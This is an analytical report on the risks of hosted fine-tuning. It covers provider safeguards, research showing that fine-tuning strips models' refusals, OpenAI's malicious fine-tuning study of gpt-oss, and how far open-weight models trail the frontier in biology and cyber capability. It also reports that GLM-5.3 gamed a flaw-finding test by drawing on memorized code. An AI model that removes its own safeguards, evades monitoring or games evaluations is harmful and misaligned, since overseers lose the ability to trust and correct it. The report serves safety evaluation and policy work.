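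**Customer vetting.** OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini only to organisations that had verified their identity, according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. Microsoft's invitation-only access to GPT-5 fine-tuning is stricter, as was OpenAI's private beta, which had a few dozen customers, a small enough group for staff to know each one. A provider can use vetting to identify who is answerable for an account, but not to determine what a particular employee intends or whether the person using the account is the one who passed the check.

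**Screening of training data.** OpenAI automatically screens both the training file and the test file. A training file for reinforcement fine-tuning can hold up to 50,000 examples, which makes manual review impractical. Screening can catch openly harmful examples but is less reliable for dual-use material. It also happens before training, so it cannot show how the model will change. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals without the customer intending it.

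After a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers in any category fail.

The tests measure whether a model has become more willing to produce forbidden content, not whether it has become more capable. None of the 13 categories covers skill in biology or in finding software vulnerabilities, so a model could pass all of them and still be much better at troubleshooting a laboratory protocol than it was before fine-tuning. That improvement would be a legitimate biology company's reason for fine-tuning the model. A provider worried about the most severe misuse would need to add capability tests and then decide what to do about honest customers whose models score highly.

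**Monitoring of outputs.** The provider runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, for example, describes a process in which the customer uploads a dataset and then reaches the fine-tuned model through an address on Google's cloud. The provider can therefore examine prompts and answers over weeks or months and notice a pattern that no single training file would show. It can't see what the customer does with the answers or what they ask other models.

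Monitoring can also conflict with business customers' wish to keep their data private. AWS promises them that their proprietary data never leaves its secure environment. When a customer fine-tunes Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, Amazon hosts the model and Anthropic is the developer, so Anthropic's knowledge of any misuse would depend on what the two companies have agreed.

**Withdrawal.** A provider can close an account, disable one fine-tuned model or retire the base model for everyone. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it reserves the right to move faster when safety requires it. Withdrawal works only if the provider holds the sole copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw them. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* reports that Tinker lets customers download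 their fine-tuned models. Thinking Machines cannot disable the downloaded copies. No provider can take back answers that a customer has already received.

Together, these controls can reduce how many people attempt misuse, how many succeed, and how long they can continue. They do much less to reduce how capable the model is for someone who gets past them.

### How close hosted fine-tuning comes to open weights

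Published research has found that customers can defeat controls of this kind. Henderson, Qi and colleagues concluded in the Stanford HAI brief that a closed model that customers can fine-tune through an interface is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than its closed status suggests. They reasoned that the case for closed models rests largely on their safeguards, so keeping the weights private protects less than it seems to if customers can remove a closed model's refusals about as easily as a downloaded model's. They found that no available mitigation could guarantee prevention for either kind of model. They therefore advised policymakers to focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, rather than on whether a model is open or closed.

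The brief dates from January 2024, when OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or planned to. Its experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, which are now very old, and OpenAI's present checks may work better than those the researchers encountered. But the logical point does not depend on these models.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accepts that fine-tuning access allows worse misuse than prompting alone. It argues that the risk is still lower than that of publishing the weights, because even after a model's refusals are gone, the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning and so has an interest in this conclusion, but providers do have these powers. The experiments in the Stanford brief tested whether a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. They did not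 test how long a customer could misuse the model before someone noticed.

Who is right depends on the kind of misuse. If an attacker needs only one good answer, closing the account a week later achieves little, and the Stanford view is close to the truth. If the attacker needs months of help with failed experiments, or wants to run thousands of automated attacks, the host has many chances to notice, and a ban would seriously disrupt the plan.

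The Stanford argument also implies that if the safeguards on a tunable closed model fail, the danger depends mainly on how capable the base model is. A closed model much more capable than the open-weight ones would then be more dangerous than they are for as long as a customer kept access to it.

### Hosted fine-tuning as a stage before release

Thinking Machines also proposes that developers use hosted fine-tuning as a step toward publishing weights. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supports, then use what it learns to decide whether to open the model further.

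Defenders would first get early access to the model by prompting, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before the public had it. Anthropic similarly gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders would then get to fine-tune the model for their own work. Thinking Machines illustrates the benefit with a cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which the winning team fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Vetted safety researchers would get direct access to the model's internal workings, and the public would get monitored access. The weights might be released after that, but the company stresses that they need not be.

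Hosted fine-tuning shows a developer early on what people will do with a model once they can change it, and this access is partly reversible. A developer that sees many attempts at misuse on its own servers can still decide not to publish the weights. For this to work while the weights are private, the host would have to prevent customers from downloading their fine-tuned versions.

Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights at the same time as it made the model available on its Tinker fine-tuning service, so there was no earlier period when the public could only fine-tune it through a hosted service. The company justified this by the model's modest capabilities and by tests, including malicious fine-tuning, from which it concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The proposal is therefore still largely untried on a model clearly more capable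 than any that people can already download, which is the case where it would matter most. Thinking Machines also does not specify what evidence should allow a developer to move from one stage to the next, or what should make it stop.

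## How much harmful capability fine-tuning adds

Much of the public evidence comes from one experiment, OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity before it published the weights in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had tended to report how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues note that this omits what a determined attacker could do by retraining the model. Thinking Machines ran a similar test on Inkling a year later. OpenAI's scores are now out of date, because open and closed models have both improved a great deal, but they still help to explain where the gains from fine-tuning come from.

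### The attacker OpenAI simulated

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect specialist data. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

That budget is generous for a model of this size. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would have cost about $4 million. At that price, the attacker could have spent as much on computing as OpenAI spent on the run, and would mainly have lacked expertise. The researchers also used the internal system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match.

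The researchers tested two of the three kinds of capability that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model to be far from the framework's threshold and did not expect a little more training to change that.

The design allows a rough separation of lost refusals from added capability. Let R be the score of the released model, A the score after training against refusals only, and M the score after the full malicious fine-tuning. The total gain is then

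M − R = (A − R) + (M − A)

The first bracket is the gain from no longer refusing, and the second is the gain from everything else, which in biology meant specialist data and practice at using a web browser.

The comparison included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. The biology tests used an internal version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. The cybersecurity tests used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

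### Biology

OpenAI used Gryphon Free Response and three other biology tests of its own. Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting is a multiple-choice test of know-how that people outside the field rarely have. ProtocolQA Open-Ended asks the model to find mistakes in published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench, a new test, does the same for 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and are not available online.

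The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss compared. The expert figures for Tacit Knowledge and TroubleshootingBench come from the model card.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | Within noise of all three | Above the baseline of about 20% |
| Tacit Knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
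| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the baseline of 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly above all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert, at 36.4% |

The one-point lead over o3 is best treated as a tie. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which gives results for the final release, OpenAI reports o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge as well.

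SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. That lead is not very firm, because OpenAI says the browsing tool used with the DeepSeek model introduced some uncertainty. In a wider assessment that included longer tasks and manual probing, SecureBio ranked gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

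The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models by a statistically significant margin on TroubleshootingBench, the test least likely to reward memorised text. This is evidence that gpt-oss added some capability to what open-weight models already offered. The original gpt-oss also beat them by a statistically significant margin, so the ordinary release already had this advantage before any malicious fine-tuning. Some of the lead may come from tools, since the other models were not given the same ones.

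### How much came from lost refusals

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to the browsing tool, which leaves a fairly small role for the specialist data.

The individual tests support that reading. Gryphon Free Response was the only test on which the released model often refused, and it scored zero there. The other three tests use harmless questions that it was willing to answer, so A − R must be close to zero on them, and any gain must have come from browsing or data. On Gryphon, the three rival models scored about the same as the fine-tuned gpt-oss once the researchers had bypassed the models' refusals, even though none had received malicious training in biology. Most of the jump from zero therefore probably came from exposing knowledge that gpt-oss already had.

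Early experiments had shown that the model fell furthest short of experts at debugging protocols, so the researchers tried to teach it this skill directly. They built a training set by using o3 to insert errors into ordinary protocols. The model still did not reach the expert baseline. According to the model card, all the models tested on ProtocolQA, including o3, scored below even the median expert's 42%.

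Browsing is harder to classify because training a model to search better puts little new knowledge into its weights but improves the answers a user gets. Someone searching the web without the model could find some of the same material, though perhaps more slowly and without knowing which parts to trust.

Wallace and colleagues also looked at whether gpt-oss lacked knowledge that an attacker could put back. OpenAI had filtered harmful documents out of its pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. If the cut had removed much knowledge, gpt-oss should have trailed o4-mini in biology once both models had stopped refusing. Because it did not trail, they infer that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

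This comparison tests the effect of halving ordinary biology data. It is much weaker evidence about the documents the filter removed completely, and the researchers acknowledge that restoring those might produce further gains. Many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, but reinforcement learning is better suited to improving reasoning.

The researchers then used more computation per question. They had several copies of the model answer each Tacit Knowledge question independently and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the score either.

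### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity training barely improved the model's performance. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on a held-out professional-level set. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional set, but the difference was within the 95% confidence intervals. In the model card, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

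A harder test used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out an operation from beginning to end. OpenAI rated four easy and one medium, and Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could solve all five. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

According to the paper, training added little because the methods that had worked in biology were less useful here. Removing refusals could not help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Browsing did not help much either, as the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

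Most of the failures the researchers observed were failures of general agentic skill, meaning the ability to carry out a long task over many steps, and had little to do with cybersecurity. The model lost time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively in such skills before the experiment, so they were not surprised that a few hundred more challenges made little difference.

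They tried other ways to raise the score. They trained the model to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and they had it choose among several possible next steps. They also estimated the effect of letting it retry. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. To extrapolate further, they fitted the curve

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

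where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how independent the attempts are. Suppose p is 5%. If the attempts are fully independent, α is 1, and 12 attempts solve 46% of the challenges. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is only 0.5, the same 12 attempts solve 16%. With the values they fitted to gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-equipped attacker might manage that on a private copy of some software. It would be a poor plan against a live system whose owner could notice.

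The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that the training was not good enough. Wallace and colleagues say that their dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also basic, and other researchers have had better results by dividing a task among several copies of a model. A team with better data might have got better performance from the same weights.

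If the diagnosis is right, the danger in cybersecurity should grow mainly with models' general agentic skill, whether or not anyone fine-tunes them for attack. Developments since 2025 fit this prediction. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. The zero scores on the cyber ranges date from the summer of 2025 and are no reassurance about current models.

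### The decision to release gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training system had not brought the model to that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because on most tests some existing open-weight model already came close.

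The answer to the second question changed during the work. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which gpt-oss beat by a few points on SecureBio's tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI's follow-up comparisons found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These releases from other companies reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks.

Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. In response, it added training data on protocol debugging and a new test of that skill.

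OpenAI rejected a reviewer's recommendation to calculate how well an attacker could do by using a closed model wherever it answers and an open-weight model wherever it refuses. OpenAI replied that the closed models, apart from Gryphon, hardly refused its harmless substitute tasks, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious ones. That is a fair objection to running the calculation on those tests, but it also means the tests cannot measure how much protection a closed model's refusals provide, which is an important part of the case for restricting fine-tuning.

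METR (2025) classed six of its recommendations as highly urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five. The exception was a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

o3 had already exceeded the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four standard biology tests at the time. METR thought the exception, ProtocolQA, might therefore be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. Outsiders can therefore check the claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss resembled o3 more easily than the claim that a model at o3's level was safe to release.

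METR's review was deliberately narrow. It did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with greater resources than the study assumed. The threat model also excluded the possibility that a biology company would retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before it could publish its review. It reports making one material edit at OpenAI's request, without changing its conclusions.

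Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release of gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they described the net new harm as "limited". Neither statement means that the release added nothing.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Only gpt-oss received malicious fine-tuning and OpenAI's browsing tools, which makes the decision to release it look safer. If gpt-oss barely led its rivals with that help, it would probably have led them by even less had they received it too. Wallace and colleagues make a similar argument and note that they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model.

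The same shortcut weakens the study as a measure of what an attacker could do with open weights. The fine-tuned gpt-oss score is only a lower bound on that capability, since a fine-tuned Kimi K2 might have narrowed or closed the gap to o3.

A model's rank also depends on which tests the evaluators choose, because most tests measure a single difficult step. Some of the confidence intervals are several points wide, as large as many of the differences being measured. Test scores also leave out practical matters such as how easy a model is to run and how often it invents facts. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b, without browsing, gave wrong answers 78% of the time on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A novice following the model's instructions in a laboratory might have trouble telling which ones are correct.

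### What the study implies for a hosted frontier model

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned open-weight model with a stronger closed one. The comparison puts some limits on what the marginal uplift from fine-tuning access could have been in 2025, but it does not measure that uplift, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the closed model as a malicious customer would.

The non-refusing version of o3 roughly approximates the model a customer would have had after fine-tuning away o3's refusals without teaching it anything. Such a model would have done about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests and mostly better on OpenAI's own. So if o3 had been the best model available for fine-tuning, removing its refusals alone would probably not have given attackers much they didn't already have.

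However, OpenAI had already released a stronger closed model, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025 and treated it as having High capability in biology. A similar service for that model could have added more harmful capability, because the model was more capable to begin with and the open alternative was the same.

How much specialist training would have added to o3 is unknown, and its importance depends on whether the safeguarded model answers the question. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the best fine-tuned open-weight model scores 47 and the fine-tuned frontier model scores 55. If the safeguarded frontier model answers and scores 50, it already beats the open-weight model, so fine-tuning access adds 55 − 50 = 5 points. If it refuses and scores 0, the user's best alternative is the open-weight model, so access adds 55 − 47 = 8 points.

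Most of OpenAI's tests were of the first kind. On those, the safeguarded o3 already roughly matched or outperformed the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so almost all of the marginal uplift would have come from what specialist training could add to o3. For openly malicious requests, which the safeguards are meant to stop, the open-weight model would have been the relevant baseline.

A frontier model might gain more from cybersecurity training than gpt-oss, which gained little. Like gpt-oss, frontier models have had extensive training in general skills, which is a reason to expect small gains. But gpt-oss never completed a cyber range unaided, so reinforcement learning on the ranges themselves would have had almost no successes to build on. A model that occasionally completes a range could learn to do so reliably. OpenAI's experiment did not test this.

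A customer would also have less control than OpenAI's researchers, who could choose the training method, the tools and the amount of computing. A customer of a hosted service has only the options the provider offers. A developer that runs the same kind of worst-case test on its own frontier model will therefore tend to overestimate what an ordinary customer could achieve, which is safer than underestimating it.

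### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines had to decide whether to release Inkling. It did its own safety testing, gave four outside organisations early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. One of these organisations, FAR.AI, focused on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants" of Inkling, which the company used to estimate the model's latent capability without safeguards. In the notation used above for gpt-oss, testing such a variant gives A, the score after a model stops refusing, but not M, which also includes specialist training. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test for a lighter version released two weeks later. The company found no material uplift over existing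 open-weight models in either case. Neither card gives the variants' scores, so readers cannot calculate, as they partly can for gpt-oss, how much capability the refusals had hidden.

The conclusion is easy to believe because Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model when it came out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 29.7% without tools, against 40.1% for GLM 5.2. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Inkling and Kimi K2.5 scored within a point of each other on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. These scores don't establish how Inkling compares with other models in a dangerous field, but an attacker looking for general scientific ability already had better options.

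Thinking Machines goes further than OpenAI by also considering whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its suitability for customisation, or its accessibility could make an existing harmful capability much easier to use. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

OpenAI noted that gpt-oss handled only text, which limited its use for laboratory work that depends on visual inspection. Inkling accepts images. The two models could therefore get the same score on a written biology test and still differ in how much they help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment, because only Inkling could examine a photo of it.

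Accessibility can change just as much when the frontier doesn't. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, spread over several of NVIDIA's most expensive chips. Inkling-Small can run on one such chip, and it scored slightly higher than Inkling on GPQA (89.5% against 87.2%). Inkling-Small would raise little concern under a test that only checks whether a new model beats the best existing one, although it puts a similar level of scientific ability within reach of more people.

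Open-weight models have also improved since OpenAI's study, so an attacker who fine-tunes one today starts from a much more capable base than OpenAI tested. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0% in 2025 and Inkling scored 46.0% in 2026. The two developers may have used different set-ups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Neither assessment shows how risk changes with an attacker's budget. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, which offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to study such safety questions, describes the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk as "poorly understood", even after the gpt-oss study. OpenAI tested a very large budget, whereas a customer of a hosted service might spend a few thousand dollars. The smaller budget could be nearly as effective on tests where most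 of the gain comes from removing refusals, as seems to be the case for Gryphon Free Response. On protocol debugging, OpenAI fell short of the experts even with its large budget.

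## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The marginal uplift from fine-tuning a current frontier model depends mostly on how far that model leads the best open-weight one before anyone fine-tunes either. Let F and O be the scores of the two models once neither refuses, and let g and h be what specialist training then adds to each. The difference after fine-tuning is

F1 − O1 = (F + g) − (O + h) = (F − O) + (g − h)

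In OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, specialist training added fairly little once the model stopped refusing. If that is true of both models, or if training helps both about equally, g − h is small and the capability gap F − O accounts for nearly all of the difference. The gap matters less for questions that the safeguarded frontier model answers anyway.

Evaluators approximate F − O by comparing closed models, tested with the provider's safeguards switched off, to open-weight models that rarely refuse requests. They often report the result as a *capability lag*, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with equal measured capability.

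### How scores become months

A simple rule for the lag comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

lag = D − T

The lag here is the time between an open-weight model's release and the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the general index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

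Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

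That figure depends on a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. This fits the measured gap better than the headline figure does. The gap averaged 8 points over the same period, and Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points takes nearly seven months.

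The gap may be even longer than six months. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. It also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate it if evaluators run open-weight models through outside hosts that degrade their performance.

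It is also unclear whether the general gap is closing. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used other external data and found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

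Even doubling Epoch's stricter figure gives a lag of only 12 months. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are both older than that, so these disagreements matter mainly for newer models.

### Cybersecurity in mid-2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most detailed public measurement of this gap in a hazardous field. AISI used two methods to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the models it thought most likely to lead among open-weight releases.

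The first test had 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest suit someone with a technical background but little experience in security, while the eight hardest typically require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) each. The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model's results were averaged over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

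On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. Both of those models were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

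V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than this summary suggests. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such simulations than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The distinction matters for fine-tuning because Wallace and colleagues found that a few hundred more hacking challenges did little for a model whose main weakness was long tasks.

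The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices:

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker could run about 45 tasks with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Where failed attempts carry no penalty, the extra attempts can make up for some lack of skill. A comparison that gives every model five attempts doesn't account for this advantage.

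AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns against using its results to draw conclusions about fields other than cybersecurity.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure with different tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The scores, in per cent, show how far GLM-5.2 trailed the strongest closed models of the time.

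| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

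GLM-5.2 looks almost level with the frontier on GPQA, where every model scores near the top, but it trails Mythos Preview by 36 points on ExploitBench. On software tests, it is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public one and 36 behind on the one CAISI keeps private, which supports the suspicion that public benchmarks understate the gap. Part of that difference may only be because the public test has become easier.

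Percentages are awkward to compare across tests of different difficulty, so CAISI also places models on a common scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

ratio of odds = 10^(lead/400)

On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 2.4 to 1 and GLM-5.2's were about 0.65 to 1. The ratio of 3.7 corresponds to a lead of roughly 230 points on that test alone.

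In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the two institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The institutes chart the average for the leading US models, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives as 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe level of exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

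In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Measured by first success, the lag on this simulation was about three months. But the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten, a rate Kimi K3 had not matched. The network has no active defenders, and the institutes call their results preliminary.

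### When the frontier jumps

The marginal uplift can grow even when the lag is steady or shrinking. In the invented series below, the best open-weight model always reaches the frontier's score four months later. The frontier gains two points a month, except for a jump between May and July.

| Month | Frontier | Best open-weight | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 32 | 4 | 8 |
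| March | 44 | 36 | 4 | 8 |
| May | 48 | 40 | 4 | 8 |
| July | 60 | 44 | 4 | 16 |
| September | 64 | 48 | 4 | 16 |
| November | 68 | 60 | 4 | 8 |

If fine-tuning helps both models equally and the safeguarded frontier model refuses the task, fine-tuning access is worth 8 points in May and 16 in July, although the lag is the same in both months.

The measured lag can stay at four months even if the open-weight model doesn't reproduce the jump. If it scores only 49 in November, the earliest closed model to score at least 49 is July's, because no closed model scored between 48 and 60. D − T is still four months, but the gap is 19 points instead of 8.

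Similarly, AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before the jump. It was four months behind Opus 4.6 and scored 36 points below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether later open-weight models would make the same jump.

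Steady exponential growth has a similar effect without any jump. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the length of cyber tasks, in hours of expert work, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months. Open models can therefore complete tasks about half as long as frontier models can. In early 2026, the frontier was three hours, so the difference was about an hour and a half. If the frontier reaches 12 hours and the lag holds, the difference will be about six hours.

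### GLM-5.3 and Zero Energy

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic then tested it on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On this measure, an open-weight model had reproduced the April jump within about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly about the dangers of open weights, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

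Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) quotes Irregular calling this its strongest result for an open-weight model.

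Irregular also reviewed successful runs on a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that the testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80% of those runs, the model had drawn on code it had memorized in training. Its scores may therefore overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software, though Irregular has seen the same behavior in closed models.

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai, the model's developer, as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after pretraining. On a private Anthropic exploit test, GLM-5.2 solved none of the tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 4%. If Z.ai's account is right, further training can add a good deal of cyber capability to an existing open-weight model, which OpenAI did not achieve in its experiment with gpt-oss. Evaluators who tested GLM-5.2 as released in June would also have underestimated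 what its weights could support. But few attackers have the data and staff of a leading developer, so GLM-5.3 is a better guide to the most that further training could add than to what a typical malicious user would achieve.

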